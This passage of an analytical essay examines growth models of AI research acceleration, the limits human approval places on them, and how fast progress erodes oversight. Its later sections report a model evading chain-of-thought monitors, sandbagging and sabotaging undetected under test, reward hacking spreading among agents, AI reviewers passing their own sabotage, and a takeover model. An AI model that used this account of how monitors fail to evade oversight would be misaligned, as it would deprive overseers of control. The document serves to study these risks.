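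The value −0.4 comes from a study of American manufacturing. In a post that Forethought quotes, the research group Epoch AI argued that if labour and compute were as hard to substitute for each other in AI research as labour and capital are in factories, a software-only explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Under that assumption, the tenfold pace in Chan and colleagues' calculation would also be impossible, whatever the value of r.

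The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ. It is 2 at ρ = −1, 32 at ρ = −0.2 and 1,024 at ρ = −0.1, and at ρ = 0 there is no ceiling. Forethought puts estimates from the wider economy at −1.2 to −0.15, but it thinks the most likely values for AI research lie between −0.2 and 0. Economists usually measure ρ where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, so applying their results to a million-fold increase in labour extrapolates far beyond their data. Those data also cover increases in the number of workers, but not in how smart or fast they are. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments.

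A sceptic can answer that small experiments tell researchers little about the largest systems, and that a company can never run many experiments close to that size. Forethought replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of experiments near the largest scale that the world could run has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence that the number of such experiments doesn't strictly limit progress, but weaker evidence about a future in which compute stops growing, because total compute grew enormously over that decade. Forethought gives only a 10% to 40% chance of a very large software explosion, in which effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold in under a year on fixed hardware.

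Whitfill and Wu tried to measure directly how easily compute and staff can replace each other in AI companies. They collected 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how each company's mix of compute and staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If companies switch heavily to whichever input gets cheaper, the two are good substitutes. This is measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1−ρ). Values above 1 mean that the inputs replace each other easily, and values below 1 mean that the scarcer one limits output.

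Two versions of the model gave opposite results. When the input was raw compute, σ was 2.58, so labour could largely replace compute. When the input was the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

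We can't tell from the data which version is right. Lacking better figures, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research and training compute. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the result if the true ratio was constant, but if it changed over the decade, both values of σ could be wrong.

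Whitfill and Wu also work out what an explosion requires in each case. If σ is above 1, λ must exceed β, which is the usual condition. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, so that ideas get easier to find as software improves. They find this implausible, because a fixed team of humans could then have set off an explosion without AI. If σ is exactly 1, compute sets no ceiling but still contributes to progress, so λ multiplied by labour's share must exceed β. If Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.40 describes labour and compute together, labour's share would have to be more than 72%. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of training models. At that share, r would fall from 1.39 to 0.46, and progress would gradually slow without hitting a hard ceiling.

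### What current measurements imply

These calculations begin after AI has taken over all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether the loop already sustains itself, meaning that AI progress would keep accelerating even if staff and compute stopped growing. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score.

Their calculation follows one cycle of the feedback loop. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. They also estimate that efficiency and total research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, so over time each doubling of research effort has produced about one doubling of efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, the extra 4.5 points must therefore double research productivity, which requires a gain of about 15% per point. Reports of how much AI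 speeds up engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research productivity by only about half, and each cycle would produce a smaller improvement than the one before.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, though the return per point has been rising. The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. One estimate they cite, which counts every stage of development, is tenfold a year. Substituting it for their threefold figure, with everything else unchanged, would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself. Another estimate, 2.5-fold a year for the initial training of the largest models, would raise the threshold to about 18%. The 9% figure is also uncertain, since much of the evidence for it comes from engineers'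 own reports of their productivity.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds the same weak point with a different model, which separates two kinds of progress that r combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it gets from each unit of compute on those tasks. If capability is too low, the tasks that only people can do limit progress, and if efficiency is too low, a fixed amount of compute has to cover more and more tasks. An explosion requires returns above 1 for both.

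Using recent data, Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. That share rises from zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. His model includes the compute that runs automated researchers but not the compute for their experiments, so the need for experiments could make an explosion less likely than his 49% suggests.

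AI progress may also accelerate only briefly. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case where AI helps to improve some algorithms much more than others. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of the computation. If AI makes one of them need almost no computation, overall efficiency doubles and then stops improving until someone makes the other more efficient. They also distinguish the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad ones that affect the economy. The narrow skills could improve very rapidly while the broad ones improve at an ordinary pace, for instance because good data on practical work are scarce. Progress in biology and many other fields depends on physical experiments, which can be slow and expensive however good the AI is.

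### Hardware and the wider economy

Compute limits AI progress only while the amount of compute is fixed. Over a longer period, AI could help design better chips, and its earnings could pay for more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models both effects. In its model, progress in one field of research helps the others, and higher economic output pays for further research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if none is strong enough alone.

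In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, Davidson and colleagues find that automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. A singularity is the point where quantities in the model become infinite, so the result means that growth accelerates until the model no longer applies. They find that hard-to-automate tasks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

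Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the odds that each loop could sustain acceleration alone at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The two hardware loops therefore seem more likely to work, but they are slower and involve many companies outside the AI laboratory. An explosion that depended on them would be harder to keep secret and would give people more time to respond.

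### What would change if the AI were uncontrolled

These models all use slightly different symbols for the same ingredients. Suppose the developers had lost control of the AI doing the research.

| Symbol | What it stands for | What loss of control could change |
|---|---|---|
| E or L | Research labour | More if the AI stops doing other work, less if it hides its abilities or works on something else |
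| λ | The gain from extra labour | Higher if AI systems coordinate better without people, lower if they compete |
| β | How fast ideas get harder to find | Nothing, since this does not depend on who is looking |
| K | Compute | More if the AI takes over other hardware, less if owners cut it off |
| ρ or σ | How well labour can replace compute | Nothing directly |
| Human-only share | Research tasks that AI cannot do | Nothing, if these tasks are beyond the AI |

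None of the symbols represents the AI's aims or who directs it. In the model, two companies with the same values for every symbol would make the same progress, even if only one could stop its AI at any moment. The condition r > 1 requires research labour to grow with software quality, and an obedient AI can supply that labour just as well as a disobedient one.

Judging by the table, losing control could still speed progress up or slow it down by changing these values. But developers who remain in charge can also do nearly everything in the table that would speed it up, such as assigning more AI systems to research, letting them coordinate and buying more hardware. Loss of control would make progress explosive only if it moved r across the threshold when nothing the developers were willing to do would have. That could happen if, for example, an AI seized far more compute than any company could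 buy, but then control would have been lost before progress became explosive.

Economists built these growth models to find out when research accelerates, and they had no reason to include a term for human control. Its absence is not evidence that control has no effect on speed. The models show only that explosive progress does not require an uncontrolled AI, and they can't be used to estimate how often the two would occur together.

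The case for removing people is weakest if compute limits progress. At ρ = −0.4, a company with a million times today's research labour moves at 5.60 times today's pace. Even if its staff held the AI systems back so much that dismissing them doubled the useful labour, doing so would raise the pace only to 5.61 times today's. Doubling the compute instead would almost double the pace. The company would therefore gain far more from another data centre than from giving up supervision, and an AI that wanted faster progress would also benefit more from extra hardware than from independence.

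People matter more if labour can replace compute more easily, and Tadepalli's model gives an idea of how much. Even with unlimited automated labour, the tasks that only people do limit research output. At his σ of 0.61, the ceiling is about six times today's output if people do half of the tasks, and over 350 times if they do a tenth. He means tasks that AI cannot do, but tasks that a company or a law reserves for people would limit research in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing research that AI could do from research it actually does, since regulation may keep people in the job.

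Human approval could be a reserved task of this kind. Forethought leaves it out of its simulation by assuming that nobody pauses the work to understand new developments, make the AI safe or assess legal risks. Its estimate of about a 60% chance of three years of AI progress in one year therefore applies to a company that has chosen not to pause for any of these reasons, whether or not its AI would obey an order to stop.

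## How far human approval limits the speed of AI research

Forethought's simulation leaves out human approval, but people in AI companies still choose projects, check results and decide whether to deploy a model. If AI does everything else much faster, the time these people take could become the main limit on progress. A company could then make its progress explosive by removing people from these steps. The speedup would depend on how much of the work people had been doing and how often the AI systems had to wait for them.

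### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl gave his name to a rule about speeding up one part of a process. Suppose AI takes over a share p of the work and does it s times as fast, while people do the rest at the old pace. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

If AI takes over 90 hours of a 100-hour research project and does that work 100 times as fast, its part takes 54 minutes. People still need 10 hours for theirs, so the whole project takes 10.9 hours and runs about 9 times as fast as before. If AI takes over 99 of the hours instead, the project takes just under two hours and runs about 50 times as fast.

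Infinitely fast AI would raise these factors only to 10 and 100. In the first case, the human part now takes up 92% of the time. Doubling the AI's speed would save 27 minutes, while halving the human part would save five hours.

Amdahl's law sets a stricter limit than most real research faces, because it assumes that the human work stays the same size and that the AI does nothing useful while people do it. A company can run other projects while one waits for approval, and staff who no longer write code can help with reviews. When people do half of the tasks, Amdahl's law allows only a doubling of output, compared with a ceiling of roughly sixfold in Tadepalli's model.

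Running projects in parallel helps least when each step depends on the result of the previous one. Recursive self-improvement works this way, because a better system can't speed up research until it is used in that research. The length of each improvement cycle therefore matters more than the number of projects under way.

### Ord's theorem on generation time

Ord calls the length of that trip the generation time: how long it takes to get from one AI system to the improved one that replaces it in research. The equations in the growth models treat improvement as continuous, and when r is above 1 they predict infinite capability at a finite date. Ord replaces the smooth curve with separate steps. He writes T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on for the time each trip takes, and ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ for the capability each trip adds. His theorem states that a singularity occurs exactly when two conditions both hold:

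- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite total.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

A finite number of trips, each adding a finite amount, can only produce a finite result, so capability can grow without limit in a limited time only if infinitely many trips fit into that time. If they do, and their gains add up without limit, capability passes every level before the time runs out.

For the first condition to hold, generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough that their total is finite. Suppose the generations take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on. The total eventually exceeds any number of years, so there is no singularity even if every generation multiplies capability enormously. But if the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years, and a singularity follows even if every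 generation adds only the same small amount of capability.

Ord illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI taking over the research that doubles computing speed. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on, and computing speed becomes infinite after four years.

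Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects growth to become literally infinite. He argues that growth can be faster than exponential without heading for a singularity, and that this milder growth is the normal result once the loop's steps have a definite length.

### Adding a human sign-off

Ord doesn't apply his theorem to human approval, so this example is an inference from it. Suppose the first generation takes six months of machine time and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. The total is 12 months, so without people there would be infinitely many generations within a year. Now suppose that people take two weeks, or roughly half a month, to approve each system before it joins the research.

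| Generation | Machine time | Approval as a share of the generation | Months since the start, without approval | Months since the start, with approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 months | 8% | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| 4th | About 3 weeks | 40% | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| 8th | About 34 hours | 91% | Just under 12 | 16.0 |
| 12th | About 2 hours | Over 99% | Just under 12 | 18.0 |

Requiring human approval for each generation of AI rules out a singularity, in the sense of infinitely many generations in a finite time. If each approval takes two weeks, at most 26 generations fit into a year, however fast the machines become. Ruling out a singularity provides only limited reassurance, though, because a one-hour wait would also rule one out while allowing thousands of generations a year.

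Progress would also still be extremely fast. If each generation doubles the efficiency of AI software, by the eighth generation efficiency is doubling about every two weeks, around nine times as fast as the 4.5-month doubling Chan and colleagues start from. A year at that pace would multiply efficiency by 67 million. Something else would surely stop this pace before the year ended, but progress could be explosive for months while a person approved every new system.

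A fixed two-week wait limits the number of generations but not how much each one adds, so progress can still be faster than one doubling per fortnight. Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential even when the generation time never changes. If successive generations multiplied efficiency by 2, 4, 8 and 16, the total gain after four two-week steps would be 1,024-fold, compared with 16-fold from steady doubling. Requiring people to approve each system therefore doesn't replace a limit on how much capability may rise in a month.

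How much approval slows progress depends on how short the machine time can get. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops, such as redesigning the software around a model, take seconds but affect only a tiny part of what makes AI better at research. Improving a model's initial training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing method could take decades. A two-week approval reduces the pace by a third if the shortest useful loop needs a month of machine time, but makes each generation 15 times as long if that loop needs only a day.

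Ord sketches how an explosion would unfold if each generation of AI took some minimum time to develop. Growth first speeds up as automation shortens the time between generations, then settles at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally levels off as the room for improvement runs out. Human approval would lower the steady rate, perhaps by a lot, but the sequence could otherwise look the same.

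He closes with a warning that makes the same point without assuming a singularity. If AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of progress every year, and he thinks that alone would bring many of the dangers.

### What supervised research has achieved

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic's figure for August 2026, from an index that uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, is that AI "leads" 26% of the work. At this level, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that AI at least "collaborates" on over 90% of the work, meaning that it does large parts of a task under close human direction.

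None of the measured work reached the top of the scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes that level as AI identifying a problem, deciding what to do about it, developing and testing a solution, and deploying it without human involvement.

To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude grader assigned the levels, according to the Chinese outlet IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic's models therefore judged their own contribution. The index also describes who does the work rather than how fast it goes, so a task that AI leads may still wait days for its supervisor.

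In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI claims to have reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision.

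By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but the company had much more compute than in 2025.

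OpenAI also measured how often its agents needed help. An AI classifier sorted tasks by how long they would take a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But humans intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The company left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so the figures cover work that is relatively easy to judge.

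At least some of those interventions helped the agent succeed, whereas Amdahl's law treats the human part as a delay. If OpenAI had removed its staff from the process, it would have saved their time but lost some of the results.

OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up only a minimal fraction of what its agents write. This may be because judging which results are worth having is harder to automate than producing them, or because OpenAI prefers to keep those decisions for its staff.

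#### A first outside measurement of the pace

None of these figures measures how much faster AI itself is improving. The best evidence on that comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's researchers reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

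METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times for this estimate. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI.

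Anthropic's own recent estimates were below a doubling. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites at least 1.5 times from the technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times from the one on Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Someone who looked only at the public models could still argue that there had been one sudden jump and no lasting change of pace.

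The estimate depends heavily on how METR analyses the data. Lorica reports that different ways of handling the benchmarks produce estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that adding other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4 times. The tests also favour tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

Outsiders can't resolve these doubts, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR's study is still stronger evidence than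 a company's account of itself, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

People stayed involved during this acceleration. Employees told METR that AI advances research mainly by helping people rather than through fully autonomous contributions, and McCandlish reads the report as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But METR sees "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

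Earlier in the year, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking that AI research could accelerate substantially before AI had fully automated it. If the new estimate is roughly right, that has now happened, which counts against the idea that progress can't accelerate much until people are no longer involved. But two years of progress in one is well short of an explosion, and it doesn't show whether supervised research could reach ten times the old pace.

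Ord shows that returns over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out explosive progress without strong assumptions about the shape of the growth curve. Simply extending the trend is therefore unreliable. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in this conclusion. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times.

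The closest thing to such a report so far is a set of dates that METR gives for three unreleased Anthropic models. According to The Indian Express, their training runs finished in July, in August to September, and in September to October. The runs ended a month or two apart, but that gap doesn't measure generation time, because the runs may have overlapped and the dates don't show that each model helped to build the next.

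### The growing cost of waiting for people

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual employees doesn't necessarily speed up the whole company as much. Under Amdahl's law, if AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the company would move only about twice as fast. Exaggerated answers or a shortage of compute could equally explain the gap between the employees' estimates and the company's overall speedup.

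In June 2026, however, Anthropic said that as Claude wrote more of the company's code, human review of that code had become the bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company called this a case of Amdahl's law.

In a later internal study, published on 16 October, Anthropic reported that by August the agents its employees were directing ran for six times as many hours as the employees worked. The Russian news report *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) adds that in some teams, reading everything these agents produced could take more than half of the working week. Staff also described checking results and coordinating work as serious limits on using more agents. The study drew on usage data, surveys and 17 interviews. Agent hours measure running time, not useful work, and the study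 can't isolate the effect of AI because Anthropic was growing and reorganising at the same time.

People no longer approve most of the individual steps that AI agents take. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August. An automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. Anthropic analyzed more than a billion of that month's decisions and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Reviewing a billion decisions in a month, at one minute each, would have taken about 100,000 full-time staff.

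A company can require human approval for every action, each finished task or each new AI system, and the choice greatly affects how fast research can go. A company whose staff had to approve every action could not run 30,000 agents. Approving only each new system adds little delay as long as each generation takes months, but it means that people don't read most of the work, which affects safety as well as speed.

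The Decoder describes a future in which Anthropic expects people to keep giving this kind of high-level direction. Anthropic believes it is on a path where efficiency continues to rise and a company of 100 people can do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Such a company would not necessarily make progress a hundred or a thousand times as fast, because its few staff would still have to choose among far more results than they could examine closely.

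Dropping human approval would save a larger share of development time as the AI improved, even if approval took no longer than before. In the sign-off example, dropping approval shortens the first generation by only 8%, from six and a half months to six. It would cut the eighth generation from more than two weeks to about 34 hours, making it nearly 12 times as fast. The company would therefore be most tempted to drop approval when its AI was most capable.

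The company could recover some of the time without giving up the power to refuse approval. AI tools could help reviewers work faster, or the company could begin training the next system while reviewers examined the current one, and discard the work if they found a problem. But if it started early, an unapproved system would be shaping its successor. If the reviewers often missed the deadline, their approval would become a formality.

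For now, the pressure to remove human approval is weaker than the example suggests. The machines' part of the work still takes a long time, and OpenAI's agents often need help with tasks that would take a person half a day or more. Removing human reviewers today would save some waiting but lose much of their judgement. That trade-off changes as agents need fewer corrections, because a reviewer who almost never changes anything looks to the company like pure delay, even if the reviewer is there for the rare case that should be refused.

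## How fast progress weakens human control

A company can keep all of its reviewers and still lose control of its AI systems if they produce work faster than the reviewers can follow. This can happen without the AI or its developers intending it. In a letter reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies warn of "a real risk" that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it.

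### The argument from speed

The research project AI Impacts has set out the reasoning step by step. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, which Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart wrote in 2024, has four premises:

1. Advances in AI may bring very rapid change in AI, in other technologies and in society.
2. Faster change gives people less control over what happens, because they need time to notice problems, understand them and choose a response.
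3. Change could become so fast that people play almost no part in the events that matter.
4. If people have no continuing part in choosing the future, it will probably be bad by human standards.

AI Impacts compares this to stopping a car. The car keeps moving while the driver reacts, and even perfect brakes can't shorten that distance. If the driver takes one second to react, the car covers about 14 metres at 50 km/h and 28 metres at 100 km/h. Suppose an AI company similarly needs six weeks to notice a fault, understand it and agree on a response. If progress were ten times faster than today, its AI would improve in those six weeks by as much as it now does in more than a year.

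METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before gives the first premise some support, although AI Impacts notes that AI may not speed up progress much more than other technologies have. The second premise is hard to deny, because having less time to think doesn't help people control events.

The third premise is the weakest step in the argument that faster progress weakens human control. It requires human involvement to become negligible, but the second premise implies only that it would shrink. People can also make some decisions in advance. A rule that automatically halts a training run when a safety test fails can keep pace with the AI, though it covers only problems that someone foresaw. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare in this way because an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. AI may also speed up the detection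 of problems as well as their creation, as AI Impacts acknowledges.

The fourth premise concerns whether the outcome would be good, so the link between speed and control doesn't depend on it.

AI Impacts also distinguishes several kinds of speed. AI systems may act faster than the people they replace, new AI systems may arrive faster, and other technologies and society may change faster as a result. In an intelligence explosion, new AI systems arrive faster. But an AI that takes thousands of actions a minute is hard to supervise even if its successor is ten years away, so people could lose control of fast-acting AI systems without an explosion.

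### Less time and larger steps

People usually learn to manage a technology by watching it go wrong. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, quoted by AI Impacts, wrote in 2021 that if highly capable AI agents follow soon after the first serious warnings, those warnings have less time to influence research and decisions.

Ord expects recursive self-improvement to speed up the work that creates risk more than the work that reduces it, such as technical safety research, deliberation inside the company, and society's efforts to understand and respond. AI can do some of the safety research, but a board, a regulator or a parliament still has to meet, hear from the people affected and reach agreement. Fast progress therefore probably threatens outside institutions before a company's own engineers.

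Ord also warns that each new model could be a larger step from the one before, leaving society no chance to learn from the harms of moderately powerful systems. Whether this happens depends on how often companies release models. Suppose a company releases one every six months. If progress becomes ten times as fast and the company keeps to that schedule, each model will improve on the last by five years' worth of today's progress. The company could keep the steps at their present size by releasing a model every 18 days, but then it would have only 18 days to test each one and learn from its use. As progress speeds up, the company has to accept larger steps, shorter tests or some of both.

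Chan and colleagues expect humans to lose expertise, and this loss could begin before AI takes over the work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that firms and individuals have less reason to invest in a skill once they expect AI to replace it. If people delegate enough, expertise is lost however fast AI progresses. Faster progress adds to the problem, because even experts who keep practising may find their methods out of date.

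### When people can't read everything

Suppose a company's staff can check 100 changes to its AI systems each week, and its developers and AI agents initially make 100. The number of changes they make each week then doubles every four months, while the number of reviewers stays the same.

| Months since the start | Changes per week | Share that people read | Unread changes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
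| 0 | 100 | All | 0 |
| 4 | 200 | 1 in 2 | About 800 |
| 8 | 400 | 1 in 4 | About 4,000 |
| 12 | 800 | 1 in 8 | About 12,300 |
| 24 | 6,400 | 1 in 64 | About 147,000 |

If the company stopped making changes after a year, its staff would need more than two years to read the backlog.

Slower growth would eventually have the same effect. If output doubled every two years, the same staff would be reading only one change in eight after six years. But the company would have six years to hire and train more reviewers. If it can double its reviewing capacity every year, it can keep up with output that doubles every two years. But if output doubles every four months, it can read only one change in four after the first year and one in 16 after the second.

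The eightfold increase in the example is realistic. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as they had before 2025. Much of the extra code may be routine, so the number of important decisions to check may have grown by less.

People can still learn a lot by reading one in eight of an AI's changes. If they choose changes at random and recognise every fault they read, they have a 93% chance of finding a fault that occurs in 20 changes, but only a 12.5% chance of finding one that occurs in just one change. Random checks are therefore good for finding the AI's bad habits but will probably miss a single act of sabotage.

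#### What AI reviewers add

AI reviewers can read every change. Suppose that eight of the 800 weekly changes are harmful, and that an AI reviewer flags 90% of the harmful changes and 5% of the harmless ones. Staff who can read 100 changes a week could check all of the roughly 47 flagged changes and a random 53 of the rest. On average, the AI reviewer would miss fewer than one harmful change a week. Without it, staff would read 100 changes at random and miss an average of seven of the eight harmful ones.

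This is a large improvement, but it depends on the 90% figure, which the company can't easily verify. If the AI reviewer does catch 90% of harmful changes, staff would find one it had missed only about once every 18 weeks. If it caught only half, they would find about five in the same period, so they could notice a serious failure of the reviewer within a few months. But in a fast-moving company, the AIs that write and review the changes might both have been replaced by then, and staff would have to start measuring again.

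How much a second AI reviewer helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. If it also catches 90% of harmful changes and its mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewer's, the two together miss one harmful change in a hundred. If both reviewers come from the same model, they may miss the same changes, and so still miss one in ten. If that model were misaligned and recognised its own sabotage, it could let the sabotage pass, and the reviewers would miss even more.

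Chan and colleagues call reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem and say that recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee. Developers may come to depend on AI oversight anyway. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) argue that human evaluation can't keep up with a self-improving system, and they include automated evaluation throughout their design for such a system. By their definition, a self-improving system must run without continuous human correction, so the choice of automated evaluator matters at least as much as the number of human reviewers.

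### Faults that reach the next model

The backlog is more dangerous if the unread changes affect how the company trains its next model. The faster progress is, the more generations of models a flaw can reach before anyone finds it, whether it got in by accident or through the misalignment cycle that Pistillo and colleagues describe. Suppose people take three months to discover a hidden flaw. If each generation takes six months to build, they can find the flaw before the next model is finished, but if each takes two weeks, the flaw may already have passed through six generations. The company could go back to a clean version, but it would lose six generations of progress, and it would need to be sure which version was clean.

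Faults can also spread between AI systems that work side by side, or appear in many of them independently. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted one cheating agent in networks of 256 agents. Some of the other agents cheated before any of their neighbours had, so isolating the first cheat would not have prevented all the cheating.

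In *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, the research group EleutherAI tries to model whether repairs keep up with faults. In the model, people and cooperative AI systems produce more cooperative AI, better monitoring and, by accident, some uncooperative AI. The uncooperative AI produces more of its own kind and gets better at hiding. With the group's best estimates of the strength of each process, about 25% of AI labour ends up uncooperative, and small changes to those estimates lead to a full takeover.

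The 25% is too uncertain to use as a forecast because several of the most important numbers behind it are barely known. The model is more useful for showing what would have to change for the danger to grow. EleutherAI thinks that almost all uncooperative behaviour today is accidental and that uncooperative AI can't yet sustain itself without human help. It considers the loss of that dependence the most important thing to understand. It also recommends re-examining old models with new auditing tools, because a rising number of detected faults would show how much earlier audits had missed. This is a good check on hidden misbehaviour, but the results may arrive after the old model has helped to build its successors.

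### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Companies supervise AI partly by reading its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. An AI monitor can search this text for signs that the model intends to cheat or hide something. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that such monitoring was harder with its new model, GPT-6 Astra, than with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

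Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. In its technical report, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI calls the decline in monitorability "substantial" and says it appears across most output lengths.

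In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. Fewer flags could mean less misbehaviour, worse detection or both. Less misbehaviour is more plausible than the monitoring results alone would suggest, because most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitors. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides secret reasoning inside ordinary text, so it may be able to evade monitors only on tasks that need little reasoning.

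Astra shows that a model can behave better and still be harder to oversee. It is less direct evidence about the effect of speed, since a design choice or greater skill could make a model harder to monitor even if companies released models slowly. But OpenAI now needs oversight methods that do not rely on reading the chain of thought, and faster progress leaves less time to develop them before the next model.

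Competition could make the problem worse. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same parts of the network repeatedly, so more of the reasoning can happen without readable text. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until people could no longer follow any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

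### Whether companies are planning to lose control

The journalist Kelsey Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, argues that declining human oversight is part of OpenAI's and Anthropic's strategy. Both companies intend to have AI do most of the work of developing better AI. People would read the AI systems' results and reports and try to check that the systems were still doing what they had been asked to do. Piper thinks people do not have enough attention to monitor as many automated researchers as the companies hope to run.

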